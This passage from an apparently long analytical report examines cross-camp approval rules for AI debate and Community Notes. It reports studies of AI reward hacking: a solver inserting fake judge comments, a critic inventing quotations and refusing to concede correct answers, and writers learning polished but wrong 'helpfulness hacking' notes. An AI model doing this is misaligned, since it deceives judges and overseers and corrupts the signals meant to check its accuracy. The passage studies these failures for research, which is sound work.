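| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Mainstream judges ended up 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with the single adviser. Among sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). The difference was larger among mainstream judges mostly because the adviser made them less accurate, not because they learned more from debate.

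A wrong adviser misled mainstream judges more easily than sceptics. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, mainstream judges kept their answer in only 39.5 percent of sessions, compared with 60.9 percent for sceptics. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often in debate (8.6 percent of sessions) than with an adviser (22.9 percent). An opposing debater therefore seems useful even for a camp whose general beliefs are correct.

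The comparison with the adviser is not entirely fair. All 68 judges worked with the adviser first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice and were probably more careful. Their initial answers were only slightly more accurate than those in the adviser sessions (63.2 percent versus 61.4 percent), but careful people may still respond better to good arguments.

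The researchers later added 184 climate claims, which only AI judges assessed. Debate again gave steadier results than a single adviser, whose confident errors sharply reduced accuracy. GPT-4o's verdicts, however, depended on whether the correct debater spoke first. These tests cannot show how people who doubt climate science, including the Rurals, would respond to a debate.

### Does debate narrow the gap enough?

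Debate hardly changed the accuracy gap between Rahman and colleagues' two groups, which was 2.2 points before and 2.1 after. But a cross-camp rule depends on most judges in each camp choosing the right answer, not on the camps being equally accurate.

Suppose seven judges from each group consider every claim, each judge's accuracy equals their group's average, and all errors are independent. A verdict requires a majority in both groups.

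| Judges' accuracy | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 59% | 5% | 36% |
| After debate | 76% | 2% | 22% |
| After a single adviser | 49% | 8% | 43% |

On these assumptions, the rule works fairly well after a debate. It did much worse in the same calculation for Carro and colleagues' judges, where most debates ended without a winner, even though debate narrowed the gap far more in that experiment, from about 42 points to 26. The rule failed there because the group with the false general belief was still wrong more than half the time.

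Carro and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to questions where the evidence favours one camp, because their disputed questions were closely related to the belief that divided their groups. Many of Rahman and colleagues' claims, such as one about whether men have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, had little to do with what divided their groups, and the two groups began with almost the same accuracy. Sceptics might have done much worse if the question had been whether the vaccines were safe.

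Assuming that judges err independently also makes the rule look better than it is, since judges in the same camp tend to make the same mistakes. If all seven judges in each group always voted alike, but the two groups' mistakes were unrelated, the share of right verdicts after debate would fall from 76 to 49 percent. Wrong verdicts would rise to 9 percent, and 42 percent of debates would end without a winner.

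Rahman and colleagues' debaters also did little to exploit the judges' loyalties. In the researchers' analysis, they relied mostly on conflicting evidence and rarely on stories, empathy or building rapport. Nobody had trained them to win, though, and a debater trained to win could tell the sceptics that only people who trust the establishment believe the correct answer. That might keep enough sceptics from changing sides to block a verdict.

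### Is a blocked verdict a form of false balance?

A cross-camp rule can produce false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally well supported when the evidence strongly favours one. For example, a debate about whether human activity is warming the climate might end without a winner because one camp would not change its mind. If the organisers then announced a draw, they would mislead anyone who had not followed the argument.

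Critics of Community Notes make a related complaint. The Straits Times reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, said notes were not an adequate replacement for professional fact-checking. Indicator found false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud among the Instagram posts that AFP had fact-checked but had no note.

A cross-camp rule can also reward stubbornness. In the example of the 100 corrections, 70 correct Green errors, and Greens let 14 of these through if they accept a fifth of the corrections they dislike. If they refused every one, all 70 errors would stand, while Rurals would still accept 6 corrections of their own claims. Over time, each camp could learn that listening to the other side only makes it lose arguments.

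DiResta, who has supported the idea of Community Notes since 2022, sees the case for both sides. Among people who distrust institutions, a crowdsourced correction can have a legitimacy that professional fact-checking lacks, but only if it appears. Publishing a correction without cross-camp support would ensure that it appears, but the people who most need it might dismiss it.

Defenders of the rule can also ask who decides that the evidence favours one camp. Goyal and colleagues observe that it is hard to label notes as true or false without drawing criticism from one or both political camps. Early judgments can also be wrong. DiResta points out that rumours are potent partly because some turn out to be true. A camp that rejects an official denial will occasionally be right, and a rule that lets it block a verdict protects against accepting a false denial.

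The worry about false balance is easier to answer for debates than for social media, where a post without a note looks the same whether raters rejected fifty corrections or nobody questioned it. Debate organisers can publish more than the winner's name. They could report, for example, that 90 percent of Rurals and 20 percent of Greens found the correct side convincing, alongside an independent assessment of the factual claims. Readers would then know that the camps disagreed without having to conclude that the evidence was evenly divided. However, this doesn't help an organiser who needs a decision, and the scoring would still reward stubbornness.

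### Adding expert checks

Organisers who want more correct verdicts could combine the judges' votes with a check by experts. How much this helps depends on how the experts' approval affects the verdict. Suppose experts review the same 100 true and 40 false corrections, and approve 90 percent of the true ones and 10 percent of the false ones, whatever either camp thinks of them.

| Rule for publishing a correction | True published | False published | Green errors left | Rural errors left |
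|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps accept it | 20 | 2 | 56 | 24 |
| Both camps and the experts accept it | 18 | 0 | 57 | 25 |
| Both camps accept it, with a lower bar if the experts do | 38 | 2 | 43 | 19 |
| Either both camps or the experts accept it | 92 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The third rule assumes that asking for less support from the reluctant camp doubles the chance that it accepts a correction.

Requiring expert approval as well removes nearly all the false corrections but doesn't restore the true ones that a camp has blocked. Letting experts publish corrections on their own gets most of those published, but it abandons the cross-camp requirement, since most of the published corrections would have the support of only one camp.

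That last rule looks best in the table because the example assumes that the experts are even-handed. Suppose instead that they lean Green, and approve 95 percent of the true corrections that Rurals dislike but only 60 percent of those that Greens dislike. The rule would then leave 22 Green errors uncorrected but only 1 Rural error. Rurals would have good reason to call the process rigged, even if every published correction were true.

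Experts also have limited time. If they could check only one correction in ten, letting them publish on their own would raise the number of true corrections published from 20 to 27, rather than to the 92 possible if they checked them all. This is a serious limit on a platform with millions of posts but a minor one for an organiser who runs a few dozen debates.

In debates about facts, a sensible compromise is to lower the bar when the experts agree with the debater on the disputed facts. An organiser might then require the debater to persuade 35 percent of the reluctant camp instead of more than half. A bare majority of that camp could no longer block a well-supported answer, but the debater would still have to persuade a substantial share of it. The camps should help choose the experts before anyone knows the question, since otherwise they will argue about the experts instead of the evidence.

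On questions of value, such as who ought to pay a carbon tax, the bar should stay where it is whatever the experts think.

### Giving more weight to judges with good records

Another option is to let some judges count for more than others. Goyal and colleagues do this for Community Notes by adding one number, ρᵤ, for each rater:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + ρᵤ × iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The new number measures how closely a rater's judgments follow the estimated quality of notes, after the model has accounted for leniency and viewpoint. The standard model sets it to 1 for everyone. A rater whose ratings still look random after that adjustment gets a lower number and has less influence on a note's score.

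Suppose that after removing leniency and viewpoint, three raters with weights of 1.2 each rate a note 0.4 above expectation, and a fourth with a weight of 0.5 rates it 0.4 below. With equal weights the note's score is the average, 0.20. With the new weights the score is the weighted sum of the ratings, 1.24, divided by the sum of the squared weights, 4.57, which gives 0.27. (Both figures ignore the small penalty that pulls scores towards zero.)

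This makes the system more resistant to careless and hostile raters. In simulated data where half the raters ignored quality, the new model's error was 37 percent lower than the standard model's. The researchers also added groups of raters to real ratings, and these raters gave zero to good notes from the other side. The targeted notes' scores moved 8 to 39 percent less under the new model, depending on the size of the attack.

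The method would do little for a true correction that a whole camp dislikes. If every Rural accepts it and every Green rejects it, the model attributes the disagreement to viewpoint, so the correction's score stays near zero and the Greens keep their influence. Goyal and colleagues designed it this way to avoid penalising raters for their politics, and in their data raters on the two sides had nearly equal average weights.

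Raters also earn credit for agreeing with the crowd's own estimate of quality, not with an outside source of truth. An expert who spots a flaw that others miss gains credit only if later ratings come to agree. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their main test on real ratings would not expose a model that was consistently wrong.

X already penalises note writers for a similar record. They lose the right to submit notes if at least three of their five most recent ones end up labelled "not helpful", and Alimohammadi and colleagues warn that such rules may create pressure to conform. A writer who specialises in correcting one camp's favourite claims is more likely to lose that right than one who writes about scams.

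Debate organisers could instead weight judges by their records on questions with known answers. They could apply the weights within each camp and leave each camp's total influence unchanged, so that the higher-scoring camp doesn't gain control. Suppose a third of the Green judges have good records, and 60 percent of those judges accept the correct answer in a debate, compared with 30 percent of the other Greens. Without weights, 40 percent of the camp accepts it. If judges with good records count three times as much as the others, the figure rises to 48 percent. It exceeds half only if they count more than four times as much. In Goyal and colleagues' data, a rater at the 99th percentile had only about three times the weight of one at the 1st.

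Such large weights would need reliable records, which take time to build. When Goyal and colleagues split each rater's history in half, estimates of the rater from the two halves had a correlation of 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50. Rahman and colleagues' judges completed about nine debates each, far too few to justify counting one person four times as much as another.

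Judges may also object to having unequal votes. Goyal and colleagues reply that the system combines information and is not an election, so it should rely more on people who have proved informative. That is a reasonable answer for questions like how far a tax cuts emissions, but a poor one for questions like who should pay, because a judge who is good at spotting false statistics has no better claim than others to decide what is fair.

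Partisans could also game the records by answering the test questions honestly to earn influence, then using it on the debates they care about. Organisers could make this harder by mixing questions with known answers into the real debates without telling judges which were which. This would work best if the test questions were as political as the real debates, since judges may be much more careful with questions about mammals and antibodies than with questions about taxes.

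## What happens when AI systems are trained to win approval from both camps?

AI systems trained to win approval from both camps will probably learn to do so, but nobody has shown that their claims stay accurate as their approval rises. The closest real-world case is Community Notes, where AI systems now write more than half of the notes that X shows. The largest of these systems uses a model trained on what raters have found helpful, but it faces no opponent. Experiments that train AI debaters do include an opponent, and the most relevant experiment suggests that an opponent reduces judge hacking but does not eliminate it.

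### Why a good measure can fail

Even if approval from both camps is a reliable sign of accuracy in notes that volunteers write, it could be a poor one in notes from a system trained to win that approval. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

Suppose 60 percent of raters in each camp approve of an accurate note. If a note contains an invented statistic, 80 percent of the raters who don't check its source approve, and 10 percent of those who do. If one rater in five checks, the note with the invented statistic gets 66 percent approval, more than the accurate one. This hardly matters while only two volunteers in a hundred invent statistics, because nearly all well-rated notes are still accurate. But if a system is rewarded for approval, inventing a statistic raises its expected reward on every note.

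Requiring approval from both camps does not help if Greens and Rurals are equally unlikely to check sources. The invented statistic loses its advantage once about 29 percent of raters know it is false, and a rival debater would gain by telling raters so.

A cross-camp rule helps protect against tricks that fool only one camp, but training can weaken that protection by turning up tricks that fool both. If one trick in ten fools the Greens, one in ten fools the Rurals, and the two are unrelated, then one in a hundred fools both. A person who tries five tricks has about a 5 percent chance of finding one that fools both, while a system that tries a thousand during training would find about ten on average.

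Even an honest AI writer will look better than it is if it picks drafts by predicted approval. If prediction errors vary as much as the quality of the drafts, and the writer picks the highest-scoring of a hundred, about half of that draft's lead over the average predicted score will come from quality and half from prediction error. This may partly explain why the Supernotes system overestimated the scores of the drafts it chose.

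### A proposal to train writers on raters' feedback

In June 2025, a few months before X admitted its first AI writer, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) proposed training such writers on the judgments of raters with differing views. Three of the researchers worked on Community Notes. In their method, called reinforcement learning from community feedback, a model would first learn to predict how various kinds of raters would respond to a note. The system would combine those predicted ratings into an expected note intercept and reward the writer when it was high. Community Notes uses the note intercept to decide which notes to show.

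Li and colleagues warned that this training could lead to "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI writer learns to produce polished, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. They also expected a writer that only maximised the predicted score to settle on a "safe, bland optimum", so they suggested extra reward for new styles or lines of research. To help raters spot such errors, they proposed a debate in which one AI attacks a note's sources and reasoning, another defends it, and the raters judge.

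Under the proposal, the writer could also exploit the model that predicts the ratings. If that model wrongly predicted that Rurals would approve of any note that linked to a county website, the writer would learn to add such links even though no real Rural cared about them. New ratings from people could correct the mistake, but only after the writer had started exploiting it.

### Who writes the notes now

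Purnell (2026) found in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for R Street, that AI's share of all notes written rose from 0.2 percent in September 2025 to 12.7 percent in March 2026. Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of publicly visible notes in the first three weeks of May. Their operators were anonymous, but Indicator believed they were hobbyists and researchers.

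The largest operator was X itself. DiResta and two colleagues reported in *Briefing* (2026) that in September 2026, six accounts run by the company wrote more than 90 percent of all AI notes and 55 percent of all notes rated helpful. All six use the Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues built. The team points out that it uses the same public interface and is subject to the same limits as outside writers, and that human raters still decide which notes appear. But outsiders have to pay for some of what X's engineers get free. DiResta, who runs an independent AI writer, would need to buy access to X's posts or to its AI model, Grok, before the program could read a correction that an election official had posted on X.

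One company therefore writes most of the successful notes, trains a model on the ratings and maintains the algorithm that scores the notes. A debate organiser in the same position would both train the debaters and set the rule that decides who wins. Independent judges would limit the organiser's control over the outcome, but outsiders would still want to inspect the training.

### How an AI writer pursues approval

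The Community Writer tries to predict what raters want at almost every stage. One model picks posts that are likely to receive a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then research each post and write up to three drafts each. One version was trained further on Community Notes data to write notes people will find helpful. Other models throw out drafts that seem unlikely to succeed, one of them by comparing each draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures.

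After the system submits a note, it checks for new ratings every minute. X groups these ratings by whether the rater falls at one end of the viewpoint scale, in the middle, or at the other end. The system can delete a note after as few as three ratings if the note looks likely to fail. In June 2026, the system produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000 of them, and X showed about 3,600.

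Other AI writers also have a strong incentive to please raters, even if nobody trains them on ratings. X sets each one's daily limit mainly by its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes

An AI writer with a hit rate of 10 percent can submit up to 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20 percent can submit up to 500, so the writers approved most often soon supply most of the notes. The hit rate excludes notes that few people have seen.

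### Do raters prefer AI notes?

Over the seven months that Purnell studied, raters found 18.0 percent of AI notes helpful and 8.9 percent of human ones. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 14.1 and 9.0 percent for notes written between February and early May 2026. By September, the rate for X's own AI accounts was about 9 percent when DiResta included the notes those accounts had deleted. Other leading AI writers did about as well, and some of the most prolific human writers did better.

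These rates are hard to compare because AI and human writers choose different posts, and most notes never get enough ratings for a decision. Purnell tried to address this by counting only notes with a final verdict. Among those, raters found 88.8 percent of the AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5 percent of the human notes. But this measure leaves out the failures that matter most for a cross-camp rule, which are notes that X held back because their support came mostly from one side.

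*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* reports a field test that compared AI and human notes on the same posts. Of the AI notes, 13.1 percent were rated helpful, compared with 18.0 percent of the human notes. But the AI usually had to wait until users had flagged a post, so its notes arrived later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. When the researchers kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged a score of 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

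The same study shows how much each camp preferred the AI's notes. These are estimated average ratings, where 0 means not helpful and 1 means helpful:

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.754 | 0.849 | +0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | +0.098 |
| Right | 0.726 | 0.738 | +0.012 |

With equal numbers of left and right raters, the AI's notes would raise the average rating by about 5 points out of 100. Under a max-min rule, the gain would be only about 1 point, because the right rated both kinds of note lower than the left did and hardly preferred the AI's. The researchers had not trained this writer on ratings, so the table shows how people respond to an AI's ordinary fact-checking. Training a writer on a max-min score would push it more toward winning over right-leaning raters.

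### Signs of writing to please

Raters' comments suggest that AI systems write in a style that people like. In the field test, raters said the AI's notes had more neutral language and better sources. Purnell also found that raters praised AI notes for their directness, sourcing and neutral tone. These qualities are good, but inaccurate notes can have them too.

In February 2026, X launched a feature in which Grok drafts a "collaborative note", raters suggest changes, and Grok decides which to adopt. De and colleagues analysed 19,146 versions of these notes. Grok adopted 37.7 percent of the suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2 percent of those that expressed a value judgment. Scores rose from the first version to the last, but only 1.8 percent of the versions reached "helpful" status. A likely reason is that few people rated them.

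Both substance and presentation seemed to affect a note's score. Scores rose by about 0.085 after revisions that took up a challenge to the main claim, and by nearly as much, 0.081, after revisions that took up editing advice. The analysis covers only 285 revisions, and the better-edited ones may have improved in other ways too.

None of these studies tested whether AI notes became less accurate as writers adapted to raters. Miller and colleagues measured ratings, speed and views. They cite a 2024 study that found 97 percent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but that study predates the AI writers. Miller and colleagues' results also combine notes from both versions of Grok, so they do not show what the extra training achieved. A writer with a good approval record can still be wrong. An AI writer among the program's top contributors wrote the false "No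 Kings" note that CJR described.

Raters can exploit the score too. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found that a small number of coordinated ratings could push some low-scoring notes over the threshold for cross-camp approval. X has since added protections. Debate organisers can reduce this risk by choosing judges at random from a large pool instead of letting people volunteer for particular debates.

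### What debate training does to judges

A note writer on X faces raters but no opponent. In debate, the opponent is supposed to make judge hacking harder, and early results were encouraging. In a 2024 experiment, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained language models to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read in full. Training the debaters to win made the judge about 4 percentage points more accurate, but training a single adviser to persuade the judge brought no such improvement.

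*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 Google DeepMind study, used more capable models and mathematics problems. A solver proposed an answer, a critic argued that it was wrong, and a weaker AI judge voted eight times on whether the solver was right. If six votes favoured the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. One model learned both roles, while the judge stayed fixed. The study compared this method with training the solver without a critic, using either the same judge or an answer key.

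Without a critic, the solver learned to hack the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic. About 90 percent of its answers contained such comments by the time training was 30 percent complete, and almost all did by 60 percent. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

With a critic, the solver did not develop these habits, and the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent with the answer key, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters more than the higher peak because, on political questions without an answer key, nobody would know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

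The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote increasingly long attacks and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Even with a limit, the critic quibbled over the wording of problems. It also stopped admitting that correct answers were correct, even though some versions of its instructions told it to admit this. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations and arithmetic errors. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge, but the solver's replies used capital letters and accusations.

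The researchers also describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training made solvers more accurate, but hacking of the judge got worse. They suggest that the problems in that experiment were too easy for the models, but the conflicting results make one success in mathematics weak evidence about politics. The DeepMind researchers expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from flattering ones on questions of value.

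Two smaller results bear on how to write a cross-camp rule. In preliminary tests, debates that permitted draws worked no better than training the solver alone. The no-verdict option may therefore not help either, although draws in a mathematics debate may create different incentives from stalemates between political camps. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster hacking than showing one, but that test had no critic, so rating two debaters who can answer each other may still work.

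### An experiment that would test the rule

A direct test would train several copies of one model to debate political questions, each with a different reward. Judges would rate the two debaters separately, because with two camps, max-min scoring is the same as equal weighting if judges must pick a winner. Each panel would have sixty Greens and forty Rurals, and every copy would get the same questions and word limits.

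The last column of the table gives debater A's reward for an identity appeal that 90 percent of Greens and 15 percent of Rurals approve of. Where there is an opponent, 45 percent of Greens and 50 percent of Rurals approve of debater B's reply.

| Training condition | Debater A's reward | Reward for the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Approval among all judges, minus B's | +13 |
| Equal-weight | Average of the two camps' approval, minus B's | +5 |
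| Max-min | Approval in A's weaker camp, minus approval in B's weaker camp | −30 |
| Pooled with a penalty | Pooled reward, minus 20 if A insults a camp | −7 |
| Max-min with no opponent | Approval in A's weaker camp | +15 |

The equal-weight condition would show whether protecting the weaker camp has any benefit beyond that of balancing the panel. The penalty condition would test a simpler remedy, and the last condition would show how much the opponent contributes.

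AI judges would stand in for both camps during training, after the researchers had checked their reactions against those of real partisans. The judges would be models from several companies, which would make them less likely to all share the same flaw. At four points during training, new human judges from each camp would read some of the debates. They would rate the debaters privately, before any discussion, and say which answer they believed. If approval kept rising among the AI judges but not among the human judges, the debaters would be exploiting flaws in the AI judges.

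Half of the debate questions should have known answers. A third of these answers should favour the Greens, a third the Rurals, and a third should contradict a mistake both camps make. The other questions should be about values. Fact-checkers would count false claims. Coders from both camps, who would not know how each debater was trained, would mark identity appeals and rate how specific each speech was. The researchers would then cut the identity appeals from some speeches and show the original and edited versions to different judges. If the cuts did not lower a debater's score, the appeals would no longer be helping it win approval. The researchers should also ask the losing camp whether it accepts the verdict.

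The experiment would need a lot of human judges. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 65 to 70 percent, researchers would need about 1,370 independent answers in each condition. Judges who read the same debate tend to make similar mistakes, so their answers aren't fully independent. If twenty people read each debate and their answers had a correlation of 0.1, each condition would need about 4,000 answers. Each condition would also need several training runs, since a model might find a trick by luck in one run.

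The results would favour the cross-camp rule if max-min debaters used at least a third fewer identity appeals than both pooled and equal-weight debaters, and if the remaining appeals no longer won them support. Human accuracy would also have to be no more than 3 points lower than under the pooled rule, including on questions where the evidence favours one camp. The researchers should set such thresholds before training.

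The results would count against the rule if debaters merely replaced insults with coded phrases, common enemies or invented figures, or if correct answers lost more often when they favoured one camp. If penalising insults worked equally well, organisers would have little reason to give each camp a near-veto. If insults became less common but accuracy did not change, the results would support using the rule to improve the tone of debates, but not treating its verdicts as more likely to be true. The main comparison should use debaters from the end of training rather than from each condition's best point, because an organiser without an answer key could not identify that point.
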